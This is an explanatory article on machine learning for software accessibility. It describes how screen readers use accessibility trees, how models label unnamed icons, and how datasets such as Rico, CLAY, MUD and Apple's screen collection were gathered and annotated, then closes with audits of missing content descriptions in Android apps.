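# Machine learning for software accessibility, and training data that misrepresents disabled users

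## How screen readers learn what is on a screen, and what machine learning adds

Machine learning for software accessibility uses trained models to supply facts about a program's interface that its developers left out, such as where the buttons are, what each one does, and whether a box is ticked. Blind people depend on these facts more than most because they use phones and computers through a screen reader, software that speaks what is on a screen or shows it in braille. VoiceOver is built into Apple devices and TalkBack into Android, while the free NVDA and the paid JAWS run on Windows. The models learn from large collections of screenshots and interface records, which can misrepresent both the screens disabled users need and how those users work.

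### Moving through a screen by ear

With VoiceOver on, a user drags a finger across the screen and hears the name of each item under it. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, a swipe to the right selects the next item, a swipe to the left selects the previous one, and a double tap activates the selected item. The display can stay black throughout. TalkBack works in much the same way, and on Windows people do the equivalent from the keyboard. Listeners hear the screen one item at a time and have to work out the layout from that sequence.

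A screen reader takes its words from the accessibility tree, not from the picture on the screen. The tree is a structured list of the screen's elements that an app exposes to assistive software. It gives each element a name, a role (button, checkbox, heading) and a state (ticked, selected). A button with the word "Pay" on it usually gets its name from that word, but an icon has no text, so someone has to type a name for it. Android calls this typed text the content description. The name that the screen reader speaks is the label.

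A grocery delivery app might show a row of small icons on its order page, including a truck that opens a map with the driver's position. A sighted customer can recognize the truck, but if the developer never gave it a content description, a TalkBack user hears something like "Button unlabeled. Double-tap to activate". O'Reilly's *Making Non-Text Elements Readable by TalkBack* gives this announcement for a camera button with the same problem. If the icon beside the truck has no description either, the two sound alike. The user can double-tap one to find out what it does, but it might cancel the order.

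Other assistive software reads the same tree. Voice Access lets people control an Android phone by speech, with commands such as "Tap compose", but such a command does not work if the button has no name. According to Google's *Use Voice Access commands*, users can also ask for suggested labels or for a number beside each control, and where there is no number they can lay a grid over the screen and pick a square. Switch Control, on Apple devices, steps through the elements until the user presses a switch to select one. It may be unable to activate a button that the developer described badly.

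### Why names go missing

Some apps are inaccessible because their developers have never heard of accessibility, lack the skill to provide it, or put it last. *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Apple, adds two causes that good intentions alone don't fix. First, many apps are built with third-party, cross-platform toolkits that have little built-in accessibility support. Developers using the game engine Unity, for example, had to buy a plugin that imitates a screen reader on a full-screen overlay, or build something similar from scratch. Second, many old apps no longer have anyone working on them, so training courses, standards and testing tools can't help. In Apple's collection of app screens, 59% had at least one visible element with no match in the accessibility tree.

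People repaired these gaps by hand long before models did. OutSpoken, a screen reader for Windows 3.1, let users name an icon and then recognised that icon by its pixels. VoiceOver still has a gesture for editing an item's label. But users must already know what a button does to label it. Volunteers can share names, but apps change often, so the names need upkeep. Zhang and colleagues judge that the largest such effort, Social Accessibility for the web, showed early promise but never had much impact.

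### What a model can supply

The most basic job is to find the elements on the screen. Apple's Screen Recognition, which came out with iOS 14, takes only a screenshot as input. A detection model draws a box around each element and gives it a type, such as slider or text field. Apple reports that the model uses 20 MB of memory and takes about 10 milliseconds per screen on an iPhone 11. A slightly misplaced box usually still works, because a double tap sends the touch to the centre of the box, which is usually still on the button.

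Boxes alone are not much use to a listener, so text recognition reads the words, a classifier sorts icons into 38 common types, and another model writes a sentence about each picture. Colour cues help identify the selected tab. Hand-written rules merge boxes that belong together, so the user has fewer stops to swipe through, and a sorting method puts the boxes in reading order. Three blind quality engineers and two accessibility engineers spent five months trying successive versions on apps of their choice.

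The best confidence threshold depends on the user. Apple set a fairly high threshold for marking icons as clickable, reasoning that screen reader users tend to prefer missed buttons to false ones. At that threshold, 90% of the icons the model marks are clickable, and it marks 73.6% of all clickable icons, missing about a quarter. For detecting elements, Apple suggests that Switch Control users might want a stricter threshold than screen reader users, because each false element adds a step and many of these users can see what the model has missed.

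Classifying icons is a narrower task. *Improving Mobile App Accessibility with Icon Detection* (Baechler and Sunkara, 2021) describes IconNet, a model Google built so that Voice Access users could say "Tap menu" in apps where the menu icon has no name. It recognised 31 icon types at launch, with more than 70 planned. A classifier can only choose from its list, so if trucks aren't on the list, a truck icon stays unnamed or gets the name of something that looks like it. Similar icons can also have different functions, and the paper leaves distinguishing them by function to future work.

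A multimodal model, which takes images and text and answers in text, isn't limited to a fixed list. Given the whole order page, it can use the words around the truck to label it "Track your order". It can also write a label that is fluent but wrong, and a listener has less to check it against than a sighted reader does.

The last possibility is to skip the label and use a computer-use agent, a model that carries out tasks by reading a screen and clicking or typing. When the customer asks where the groceries are, the agent presses the truck button and reports back. The customer no longer needs to know the button's name but must trust that the agent pressed the right one.

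### What ships in late 2026

VoiceOver Recognition supplies descriptions for screens and images that lack them, and reads text inside pictures. Apple's *Use VoiceOver Recognition on your iPhone or iPad* describes a setting in which VoiceOver says a warning word before each guess, so an unlabelled triangle in a music app may be read as "Possibly Play button". Users can replace the word with a sound or turn the warning off, in which case VoiceOver no longer marks which descriptions are guesses.

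In May 2026, Apple (2026) previewed further features for later in the year. Image Explorer will give VoiceOver users more detailed descriptions of images across the system. Voice Control will accept phrases such as "tap the purple folder" instead of requiring exact labels or numbers, and Apple gives badly labelled elements as one reason for the change. The Voice Control feature will be available to English speakers in four countries.

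On Android, TalkBack can automatically describe unlabelled icons once the phone has downloaded an icon detection library. Google's *What's new with TalkBack 13.0* announced the feature. Later versions added Gemini, Google's multimodal model, which lets users request a description of an image or the whole screen and ask questions. Google's *What's new with TalkBack 16.1* lists close to forty supported languages. Version 17.0 uses Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for the descriptions, according to Google's *What's new with TalkBack 17.0*. On Pixel 9 and later phones, image descriptions can start automatically when the user lands on an image. Google's *Use image descriptions in TalkBack* warns that some results may be inaccurate.

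Freedom Scientific, which makes JAWS, announced AI Labeler in *Download the May 2025 Update of Fusion Suite 2025* (2025), at first for early adopters. The tool identifies unlabelled buttons, checkboxes and graphics in JAWS. According to Freedom Scientific's *Download the December Update of JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion 2026*, labels that used to be a few words long are now a sentence or two, and on web pages JAWS saves the labels it makes for images for the next visit. The longer labels seem right for a product photo, but they are a lot to listen to on a toolbar with eight unlabelled buttons. A separate JAWS feature, Picture Smart AI, describes a control, a window or the entire screen and can show answers from ChatGPT and Claude together. Users valued having both, according to Freedom Scientific's *New and Improved Features in JAWS*, mainly because comparing the answers helps them catch invented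 details.

By contrast, NV Access, which develops NVDA, tested image description that runs on the user's own computer but pulled it from the 2026.1 release. Christensen (2026), NV Access's support manager, reported in *In-Process is out* that testers found it "very poor quality and worse, not accurate", and that it was a large download that slowed NVDA's start. NV Access's *NVDA Roadmap* lists both image description and the recognition of inaccessible interface elements as long-term goals. Better accuracy would not fully answer another objection, that a model may be inconsistent. NV Access's *In-Process 27th February 2025* (2025) notes that a person who moves around a program with NVDA knows it will behave identically next time. This would no longer hold if a model named the truck "Track order" on Monday and "Shipping" on Tuesday, even if both names were defensible.

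NVDA users who want such help install add-ons. mahmood (2025), in *[New Add-on] Vision Assistant Pro*, announced one on a forum for blind users of technology. It sends a snapshot of the control in focus to Gemini. In June 2026 a user in mahmood's thread reported getting descriptions of unlabelled buttons on a website where NVDA's own text recognition had failed, though this is only one person's report.

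### Annotation, ground truth and agreement

Detectors and icon classifiers learn from annotated examples. An annotation is a mark or name that an annotator, someone paid or asked to do the job, attaches to collected data, such as a box around the truck, the type "icon", or the word "truck". Ground truth is the set of annotations that developers use to train and score a model, whether or not those annotations are right. Developers cannot just copy annotations from the accessibility tree. Zhang and colleagues note that the records they collected had the same gaps they were trying to fill, so they had forty workers mark every visible element by eye.

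In any such collection, a few icon types appear often, while many others, called the long tail, are rare. Baechler and Sunkara list the back arrow, menu and star among the common types in Google's data, and "end call" and "delete" among the rare ones. Rare icons can still be important, since a caller may need "end call" to hang up. Google's team used helper models to search for rare icons and pasted extra copies of them into existing screenshots.

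Researchers often check annotations by giving the same items to two people. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time, and nearly always if the thing they were looking for was rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer.

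Suppose two annotators go through 100 icons and mark the delivery trucks. They both mark the same 5, both pass over the same 87, and disagree on the other 8, with each marking four. Their observed agreement, $p_o$, is therefore 0.92. Each has marked 9 icons as trucks and 91 as something else, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is $0.09^2 + 0.91^2$, or about 0.836. Kappa is then $(0.92 - 0.836)/(1 - 0.836)$, or about 0.51, which is middling despite the 92% agreement. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the two agree less often than chance would predict. Kappa measures only agreement between annotators, and two sighted people can agree perfectly on "truck" when a listener needs "Track order".

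### The truck icon and three gaps in the data

A company training a model to help with the truck in the delivery app may never collect the order page, because the truck appears only after somebody has paid and people who collect screens often stop before that point. The ten workers who gathered screens for Screen Recognition had placeholder accounts for apps that required a log-in, but they skipped apps that demanded card details, bank log-ins or health data. This was a reasonable way for Apple to protect the workers' privacy, but it excluded many of the screens where a wrong tap can do the most harm. A model can still work on apps of a kind missing from its training data. Apple's workers also left out games, yet one participant in its study reported a new high score in a game that exposed no accessible elements. Boxes and text look similar from app to app, which probably helps a detector.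 It is less likely to recognize a rare icon on a page that nobody collected.

If the page is included in the dataset, a sighted annotator looks at a still image of it and records what is visible. Apple's annotators assigned each element's type by visual inspection, and naming a truck icon the same way would give "truck". A model trained on that name outputs "truck" and is scored as correct, but a customer using a screen reader still doesn't know what the icon does. It might open a list of delivery charges on a product page, or book a van in a removal firm's app. Sighted people work this out from the surroundings almost without noticing, so they can easily leave it out of the annotation.

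Suppose the company trains an agent on recordings of sighted people using the shop's website, where the truck appears again. They see the truck and click it, and each recording consists of a screenshot and a pair of coordinates. A blind customer reaches the map by pressing a key to move from one control to the next and listening to each one. When a button has no name, the customer tries it and goes back if it was the wrong one. The recordings contain no examples of this. The agent may well find the map anyway, but it hasn't been trained on examples of working with someone who cannot see the pointer move, whose screen reader is focused on another part of the page, and who needs to hear which button comes next before the agent presses one that spends money.

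## How interface datasets are collected and what they leave out

Much of the research on app interfaces starts from Rico, a public collection of Android screens from early 2017. Deka, Huang and colleagues (2017) built it for five kinds of work, including searching for designs, generating layouts and modelling how people interact with apps. Accessibility was not one of the five, but other researchers soon used Rico to count unnamed buttons and to train models that name them.

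### How Rico's makers chose its screens

*An Early Rico Retrospective* (Deka, Doosti and colleagues, 2021) describes how thirteen freelancers, ten in the United States and three in the Philippines, collected the data with the help of an automated crawler. Each freelancer opened an app in a web browser, which showed live images from a real phone, and used it with a mouse and keyboard for up to ten minutes. The system supplied a name, an email address and a phone number for sign-up forms. The crawler then replayed the freelancer's steps on a new copy of the app and spent an hour trying the other controls. On ten popular apps, people and the crawler together found 40% more distinct screens than people alone. The crawler did worse on its own, largely because it could not get past log-in screens and paywalls.

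Rico's freelancers had ten minutes with an app and used a borrowed identity, so they probably did not buy groceries and wait for a driver. Rico is therefore likely to have missed order pages like the one with the truck. The team also skipped video players, photo editors, productivity apps and personalization apps, and collected only free apps, on phones, in US English. Deka and colleagues list the single language and device type among Rico's weaknesses, along with the lack of any record of the tasks people carry out in apps.

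For each screen, Rico stores a screenshot, the interactions tried, any animations, and the view hierarchy, which is the app's internal tree of interface elements. The hierarchy records each element's position, class name and, if the developer wrote one, content description. It overlaps with the accessibility tree but also includes layout containers that a screen reader normally skips. Rico's creators count 72,219 screens from 9,772 apps, but according to *PSDoodle* (2022), the released files contain 66,261 screens, of which 888 have no hierarchy information.

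### Why the tree and the picture disagree

The hierarchy supplies positions and types without manual labeling, but in Rico it often doesn't match the screenshot. In *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale*, Li, Baechler and colleagues (2022) attribute part of the mismatch to timing. Software captures the hierarchy while the app is running, so the hierarchy and the screenshot can fall out of sync. The hierarchy may then list a box where nothing is visible, or one that covers only half a button. Some developers also lay a new page over an old one without removing it. In a grocery app built that way, the hierarchy for the order page might still list the "Check out" button from the basket page underneath. A model trained on those boxes would learn to label a blank part of the order page's map as a button.

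Estimates of how much of Rico is faulty depend on how strict the test is. Li, He and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, asked annotators whether the boxes at the ends of the tree's branches matched the picture, and kept only about 35% of Rico's screens. The 2022 team, whose cleaned dataset is called CLAY, found at least one invalid element on 37.4% of 59,555 screens, even after software had removed elements that were tiny or marked invisible. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MUD*, had six students inspect 500 Rico screens, who found that 16% had only partly loaded, 21% had leftover layers in the tree, and another 2% were duplicates. A screen that fails one of these tests can still be mostly right, since CLAY's workers found roughly one invalid element for every eight valid ones.

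Elements can also be missing from the hierarchy. *Tell Me What's Next* (2024) found that some of the recorded taps it was preparing for training, on keyboards, calculators, icons and phone diallers, matched no element there. It drew a 65-pixel square around each of these taps, which preserves the position but does not name the element. If the element is also missing from the accessibility tree, a TalkBack user may not be able to reach it.

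### Discarding, relabelling and redrawing

The easiest way to deal with mismatched screens is to discard them. This may bias a collection towards well-built apps, because a developer who leaves elements out of the hierarchy may also leave elements unnamed. *Screen Parsing* (2021) describes a filter on Apple's data that kept only screens where at least 80% of the annotated elements appeared in the hierarchy. The filter made sense for a model that had to learn the hierarchy, but it removed screens with the fault that Screen Recognition was supposed to fix. The bias towards well-built apps is an inference, which researchers could test by comparing how often controls are unnamed on the kept and discarded screens.

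CLAY corrected the elements in the existing screens. Fifteen workers spent 1,577 hours marking each element as invalid or giving it a type, and Li and colleagues used the results to train models that clean further screens automatically. The types describe how elements look. For instance, CLAY combines video and image into one type because they usually look the same in a still screenshot, but they are different to a blind user because a video plays.

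Other teams labelled screenshots afresh. *VINS* (2021) describes a fully annotated collection made because Rico's hierarchies were sometimes wrong. In *Towards Better Semantic Understanding of Mobile Interfaces* (2022), Sunkara, Wang and colleagues asked 40 raters to draw boxes directly on Rico's screenshots. The raters labelled 47% more icons than an earlier set, which therefore had missed about 32% of the icons they found. A model had generated those earlier labels from boxes in the hierarchies, and people had only partly checked them.

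Sunkara and colleagues also separated an icon's shape from its meaning. Raters first chose from 77 common shapes, then chose a meaning for the twelve shapes that had several. An X can close a window, delete text or multiply two numbers, but the earlier labels had put "close" and "delete" in the same class. A telephone handset can start a call or end one, and a screen reader user who hears only "phone" can't tell which. One shape can also have two meanings on the same screen, as the team found on 11% of the screens with a play icon.

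The twelve shapes gave 38 meanings, and raters still had to mark about 15% of the icons as "other". A fixed list of meanings, like a fixed list of shapes, therefore leaves some icons out. To get beyond the list, the team had raters link each icon or form field to any text on the screen that named it. Only about a quarter of these elements had such text. This method would give a truck icon a useful name if it appeared beside the words "Track order", but not if it appeared alone.

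### New screens and human captions

Cleaning Rico could not update its old screens, so Feng and colleagues collected new Android screens for MUD between February and August 2023, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to explore the apps. At each step the model received the hierarchy as text and chose what to tap, type or scroll. It could sign in with a Google account, so it reached some pages that Rico's crawler could not. In a trial on 30 apps, it visited a median of 60% of the sections developers had declared, compared with 43% for the best older tool.

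To collect screens for the MUD dataset, GPT-3.5 explored apps by tapping elements that the interface hierarchy listed as clickable. If a developer had failed to expose a button, the model could not press it, and the screen it opened would be missing from the dataset unless another route led there. The team also chose popular apps, which average 71 million downloads. It gathered 46,000 screens, removed 22,000 with automatic filters, and kept 18,132 after six students checked the rest. A detector trained on MUD outperformed one trained on Rico, but the test screens also came from MUD.

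Scraping websites is another source of up-to-date screens. It costs less and doesn't limit a collection to one type of device, according to *WebUI* (2023), but mismatched records are also a problem in scraped data.

These boxes and types don't give a control a name that a screen reader could speak. In *Widget Captioning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) collected such names for clickable elements in Rico and in 12,000 newly crawled screens. About 5,450 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw a screenshot with one element highlighted. Their instructions were to describe the element so that people with vision impairments could understand its function and purpose. Three workers saw each element, and each worker could skip any they couldn't describe.

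The final dataset has 162,859 captions for 61,285 elements, averaging 2.7 words each. "Go back" makes up 4% of the captions. Workers saw the whole screen, so they could give two nearly identical magnifying glass icons different captions, "search contact" and "search music". These captions are closer to what a listener needs than a description of the icon's shape. But the team kept only elements captioned by at least two workers, and about 13,000 of the corpus's 74,379 unnamed elements are missing from the final set. Elements that sighted people cannot identify from a screenshot are probably over-represented among the missing ones. They may also be the hardest for blind people to identify by trial and error.

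### Apple's screens, step by step

Apple collected its own dataset of iPhone screens. Between December 2019 and February 2020, the ten workers mentioned earlier installed the 200 most-downloaded free apps in each of 23 categories of the US App Store. On every screen they visited, software saved a screenshot, the tree of elements, and the information the app exposed to assistive software. Zhang and colleagues report collecting 80,945 screens from 4,239 apps.

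Forty other workers then annotated the screens in two steps. They put a box around each visible element, using one from the app's own records if it was suitable and drawing one if not, and then gave the element one of twelve types. Three types covered content (text, pictures and icons), two covered elements that hold others (dialogs and containers), and seven covered controls (toggles, checkboxes, sliders, text fields, tab bar items, page controls and segmented controls). A researcher and a senior accessibility engineer had chosen the types by looking through 500 screens for elements that matter to assistive software. Advertisements and maps went under "other", so the map that opens from the truck icon would have had no type of its own. Workers also recorded whether an element was clickable and whether a checkbox or toggle was selected, and could answer "unsure".

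According to the supplement to *Creating Accessibility Metadata for Mobile Applications from Pixels* (2021), the data collectors worked in the United States for 1,692 hours, and the annotators worked in other countries for 5,700 hours. All of them spoke English and used smartphones. The supplement has no information on whether any of them had a disability.

The annotators worked through the screens in 20 batches. After each batch, two researchers checked 6% of the screens, a quality team checked 20%, and Apple reviewed common mistakes with the annotators. The error rate fell from 4.49% in the first batch to 1.27% in the last, and averaged 2.62%. In most of the errors, annotators had missed a picture or misjudged whether an element was clickable. These error rates are low, but they measure how well the annotators followed Apple's rules, and a still image often doesn't show for certain whether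 an element is clickable.

During annotation, Apple discarded 3,308 screens, leaving 77,637 screens from 4,068 apps. This removed 171 apps entirely. The table lists these discards and the exclusions made during collection. Its last column is inference, because Apple did not measure whom these omissions disadvantaged.

| What Apple left out | Stage | Disabled users it may affect (inference) |
|---|---|---|
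| Games and augmented-reality apps | Collection | Blind players and players who use switches, because many games draw their own controls and expose none to assistive software |
| Paid apps | Collection | People who rely on paid specialist apps, such as some that speak for users who cannot |
| Apps outside the 200 most downloaded per category, or outside the US store | Collection | Users of apps made for small groups, and disabled people in other countries |
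| Apps that required card details or a bank log-in | Collection | Blind customers who want to pay and bank without a sighted helper |
| Apps that required personal health data | Collection | People who manage a long-term condition by phone |
| Screens with much non-English text | Annotation | Screen reader users in other languages, especially those written from right to left |
| Screens that would take too long to annotate, such as those with 50 or more elements | Annotation | Screen reader and switch users, who step through items one at a time and have most to gain from good grouping |
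| Screens that accidentally showed an AssistiveTouch button | Annotation | People with limited hand movement, who use this floating button in place of gestures |
| Screens caught between two pages | Annotation | Probably nobody |

The discarded screens make up only 4% of those collected, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as opportunities for future work. Nobody can give a similar figure for screens inside the apps that the collectors skipped. These omissions may do little harm where a banking app uses the same buttons as a shopping app. They could do more harm to people who use AssistiveTouch, because its button may appear on every screen and partly cover what is beneath it.

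### Naming 327,879 icons

Apple's annotators had marked which elements were icons, but not what the icons showed. For *Towards Complete Icon Labeling in Mobile Applications* (2022), Chen, Swearngin and colleagues had 20 workers label what each icon showed. Workers saw the icon highlighted on the app screen it came from and either picked one of 90 preset types or wrote a few words. Two workers annotated each icon, a third joined when they disagreed, and a quality team checked the results. Removing items that were not proper icons left 327,879 icons, and the preset types covered 91.2% of them.

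To sort the rest, the team combined the icons' appearance with the workers' words:

1. An algorithm divided the icons into 4,000 small groups that looked alike.
2. A program found the most frequent word in the annotations for each group, treating different forms of a word as one, and merged groups that shared it.
3. Icons that looked close enough to the centre of a merged group joined it.
4. The team repeated these steps until the groups that remained were mostly jumbles of unrelated icons.
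5. Workers checked the groups and corrected 2,265 icons.

This produced 339 new types. Eight were more frequent than some of the preset ones, so the team moved them to the common set. In the end, 98 common types covered 92.8% of the icons, 331 long-tail types covered 6.7%, and the remaining 0.5% fitted no type. The team excluded most company logos because they typically appeared in only one or two apps, but kept those of log-in providers such as Google.

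The most frequent word in a group became the name of the type, which discarded some useful answers. Workers labeled truck icons "truck", "lorry", "car" and "delivery truck". The type became "truck", although "delivery truck" comes closest to the icon's purpose in a shopping app. The method worked better for two crossed arrows, which workers called "crossed arrows", "random mode" and "shuffle". The most frequent word was "shuffle", which is also what the button does.

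Truck icons make up 0.04% of the icons, or roughly 130 examples, while the back arrow accounts for 11%. These percentages don't reflect what each icon lets someone do. A user who can't find the back arrow can often go back with a gesture, but without the truck or shuffle icon, there may be no other way to see a driver's position or shuffle playback in a music app. Chen and colleagues found at least one long-tail icon on 21.7% of the screens with icons and in 61% of the apps. Even a classifier that recognized every common type perfectly would fail to identify at least one icon on about one in five of those screens.

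Rare icons are also more common in some app categories than others. They make up 8.9% of icons in photo and video apps and in navigation apps, but 2.9% in magazines and newspapers. Rico's makers skipped photo editors, among other apps, so the dataset would contain few icons for cropping or colour filters. Nearby text helps identify some rare icons, but in a sample of 2,535 icons, 47% had no text nearby.

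### When models do the annotating

Collecting and annotating Apple's screens took more than 7,000 hours of paid work, not including the later work of naming icons. Since 2024, researchers have used models for more of this work. An earlier image classifier missed a third of the icons when it was used to label Rico, though current multimodal models are far more capable.

In *Context-Aware Workflow Decomposition for Automated Mobile UI Annotation*, Parvez, Mufti and colleagues (2026) tested how best to divide annotation into steps. They gave a multimodal model screenshots that experts had already annotated and asked it to mark eight kinds of element, either all at once or over two, four or eight steps. Two steps produced the highest share of correct marks. With smaller steps, the model found more of the elements but also added more false marks. The team favoured fewer false marks because human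 reviewers have to remove them. This choice has a drawback for accessibility, because a detector trained on the results would treat a missed button as part of the background. The eight kinds cover 87.3% of the elements in the dataset, and the test did not measure how the model would do on the rest.

A model can also learn what a control does from what happens after it is pressed. Parvez and colleagues describe a project called AutoGUI, which uses language models to write descriptions of function from recorded interactions and the changes that follow. This works well for a truck icon that brings up a map when tapped, because the model can write "opens delivery tracking". But the method requires the control to have been pressed, so it can miss buttons such as "Place order", which a careful crawler will not press.

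Instructions for training agents also have gaps. In 2020, Li and colleagues generated 295,476 commands from templates that refer to a control by its name, its type or its place on the screen, as in "the icon to the right of Send". Commands based on place work for someone who can see the screen. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) includes a rule that discards instructions with words such as "parent" or "container", because these terms come from the accessibility tree, which is not available to a model that takes only pixels as input. The rule is sensible for such a model, but it may also remove some of the language that fits how a screen reader user moves through a page, such as from a group to an item inside it.

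Repeating an annotation catches human errors more easily than model errors. When one worker writes "car" and another "lorry", the icon goes to a third person. A model run twice on the same icon may give the same wrong answer both times, and the agreement would make the annotation look reliable. Sunkara and colleagues instead used models to check people, training detectors on the human annotations and sending screens back to the raters where the detectors' output differed. This probably works best for common icons, because a detector trained on very few trucks can't reliably flag a mislabeled one.

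## Audits of how many controls have a usable name

Annotators and models have to name icons because developers often don't. Since 2018, researchers have counted the missing names in several large collections of apps. Their results differ partly because they studied different apps and partly because they defined a missing name differently.

### Image buttons in Rico

The first large count, in 2018, covered image buttons in Rico. Ross (2021) gives the results for 5,721 apps in *A Large-Scale, Multi-Factor Approach to Understanding and Improving Mobile Application Accessibility*. The count included only buttons that TalkBack would stop on, and a button passed if it had a content description or took a name from an element inside it. In 46% of the apps, at least nine in ten image buttons had no name. In another 36%, fewer than one in ten lacked a name, and the remaining 18% fell in between. Most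 developers seem to have named either nearly all their image buttons or hardly any.

The rates also varied by kind of button. Ross found no name on 53% of ordinary image buttons, 86% of images that worked as buttons, and 93% of floating action buttons, the round buttons that many apps use for the main action on a screen. Google's materials may have contributed to the difference, though Ross does not claim that they caused it. In 2018 Google's guide to floating action buttons did not mention names, and the sample code left them out. The checking tool in Android Studio, Google's program for writing apps, warned developers about missing names on the other two kinds of button but not on floating action buttons.

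*An Epidemiology-inspired Large-scale Analysis of Android App Accessibility* (Ross, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the count to 9,999 apps and to other kinds of element. About 65% of checkboxes had no name, but only 4 of 309 Facebook login buttons lacked one, probably because Facebook had built the name into the button it supplied to developers. In about 8% of apps, TalkBack could focus on an average of at most one element per screen, which makes an app practically unusable with a screen reader.

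Some existing names were little help. Among clickable images with names, 47% shared their name with another control on the same screen. In an app called Ghost Sounds, the settings button, the home button and every button that played a sound were all named "Ghost Sounds". A repeated name is not always a mistake, since a music app may correctly list several songs by "Unknown".

### The same apps over 16 months

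A single count can't show whether developers fix their apps. Fok, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Analysis of Missing Label Accessibility Failures in Android Apps*, crawled 312 popular apps up to 13 times between December 2019 and March 2021. They counted each distinct image element once per app, so a back arrow on thirty screens counted once. An element failed if any of its appearances had no name. This measures how many repairs developers need to make, not how often a screen reader user comes across a nameless button. On average, 55.6% of the elements failed. They left out apps that exposed little or nothing to screen readers, so the rate for popular apps as a whole was probably higher.

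The share of ordinary image buttons without a name fell from 47.3% to 39.1% during the study. The rate showed no detectable change for other image elements, which were more than twice as common, or for the two groups combined. New elements were about as likely to lack a name as old ones. The team saw 169 elements gain a name and 38 lose one. In Amazon's Prime Video app, for example, the "Pause" button lost its name between March and May 2020, although only its height had changed slightly in appearance. DoorDash, a food delivery company, redesigned its app that autumn and added a plus button for choosing how many of an item to order, which also had no name. Redesigns can be particularly hard for blind customers, who may have memorized how to work around the old unnamed buttons.

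Fok and colleagues found that apps with more than 500 million downloads had fewer missing names, though 18 of those 43 apps came from Google. They detected no differences by popularity among apps with fewer downloads. Ross found a correlation of only −0.05 between an app's user rating and its share of unnamed image buttons. A company that collects screens from popular, highly rated apps should therefore not expect their developers to have named the controls.

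Missing names can also keep users from reaching whole screens. The average app in the study had 84 screens, and for 7.4 of them, or 8.8%, every route the crawler found went through an unnamed image element. The map behind the truck icon would be one of these screens. The crawler presses buttons whether or not they have names, but a customer who hears only "unlabeled" may reasonably decide not to press one.

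*Early Accessibility* (Haque, 2025) found that 74% of clickable images and 43% of image buttons in the MUD screens from 2023 had no content description, compared with 86% and 53% in Ross's earlier count on Rico. The lower rates may reflect progress, but MUD's crawler could tap only elements that the apps had exposed, so the sample probably favoured well-built apps.

### Elements that are missing altogether

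TalkBack announces an unnamed button, but a screen reader skips an element that is missing from the accessibility tree. Zhang and colleagues estimated how often elements are missing on iPhones by comparing their annotators' boxes with the elements that each app exposed to VoiceOver. A box matched if an exposed element covered at least 85% of it and covered no other box. For other cases, such as one exposed element that covered several boxes, the team developed rules on 150 screens and tested them on another 150.

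At least one element was unmatched on 59% of screens, and 94% of the apps had at least one such screen. The median was two unmatched elements per screen. A third of the unmatched elements were text, which a sighted person would read on the screen. On 4% of screens, the app exposed nothing.

An app counted toward the 94% if it had even one unmatched picture, and some of the pictures were only decoration, so the figure doesn't mean that 94% of apps were unusable. In other ways the estimate favors developers, because the team made its matching rules lenient and compared positions, not names. An exposed truck icon with no label would have counted as a match.

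### How the 2026 audit decided what needs a description

Computer-use agents can run into the same gaps, since many read the accessibility tree. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured the gaps in Rico and AndroidControl, two datasets that researchers use to train and test models. AndroidControl, from 2024, contains recordings of people carrying out written instructions on Android phones, with the tree saved at every step. The November 2026 audit covered all of Rico's released screens and half of AndroidControl's files, 17,373,614 elements in total.

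Most of these elements don't need a content description, so the audit began with a rule for choosing those that do. An element had to be visible and take up some space on the screen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then applied this test:

$$\text{needs}(e) = \neg\,\text{exempt}(e) \;\land\; t(e)=\varnothing \;\land\; \big(\text{image}(e) \lor \text{interactive}(e)\big)$$

An element $e$ needs a description if it shows no text ($t(e)=\varnothing$), is not exempt, and is either an image or something a user can operate, such as a button, a text field or anything clickable. Layout containers and embedded web pages are exempt.

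Coverage is the share of these elements that have a description. If $N$ elements in a group need a content description, and $D$ of those $N$ have one, the coverage of the group is:

$$C = \frac{D}{N}$$

Suppose the order page in the grocery app has ten elements:

| Element | Content description | Needs one under the rule? | Has one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back arrow | "Go back" | Yes | Yes |
| Heading that reads "Your order" | None | No, it shows text | |
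| Button that reads "Call driver" | None | No, it shows text | |
| Container for the row of icons | None | No, containers are exempt | |
| Truck icon, clickable | None | Yes | No |
| Cancel icon, clickable | None | Yes | No |
| Help icon, clickable | "button" | Yes | Yes |
| Photo of the groceries | None | Yes | No |
| Decorative wavy line, stored as an image | None | Yes | No |
| Empty field for a note to the driver, with a hint | None | Yes | No |

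Seven of the ten elements need a description and two have one, so coverage is 2/7, or about 29%. Several of these decisions are debatable. The help icon passes, although "button" doesn't tell a listener what it does. If it failed, coverage would drop to 1/7, or 14%. The wavy line fails, but most listeners would rather not hear about it, and excluding it would raise coverage to 2/6, or 33%. The note field also fails, even though TalkBack can read its hint, a short prompt that the developer stores separately. Counting the hint as a name would raise coverage to 3/7, or 43%.

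Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore also report coverage for a narrower group, tappable graphics with no text. These graphics are not just decoration, because tapping them does something. On the order page, they are the back arrow, truck, cancel and help icons, and coverage is 2/4.

To check the rule, the two researchers separately coded 300 elements by hand. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.91 on whether each element had a description, lacked one or didn't need one. More than half of their disagreements on this question were about whether an unnamed element needed a name. The high kappa is good evidence that two people can apply the rule consistently, but weaker evidence that the rule picks out the elements listeners care about, since both coders had designed the study.

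### What the audit found

Of the 17.4 million elements, about 1.97 million needed a description. Of those, 17.74% had one in Rico and 57.27% had one in AndroidControl. For tappable graphics alone, the figures were 33.20% and 62.75%. Even in AndroidControl, the newer collection, more than a third of tappable graphics had no description.

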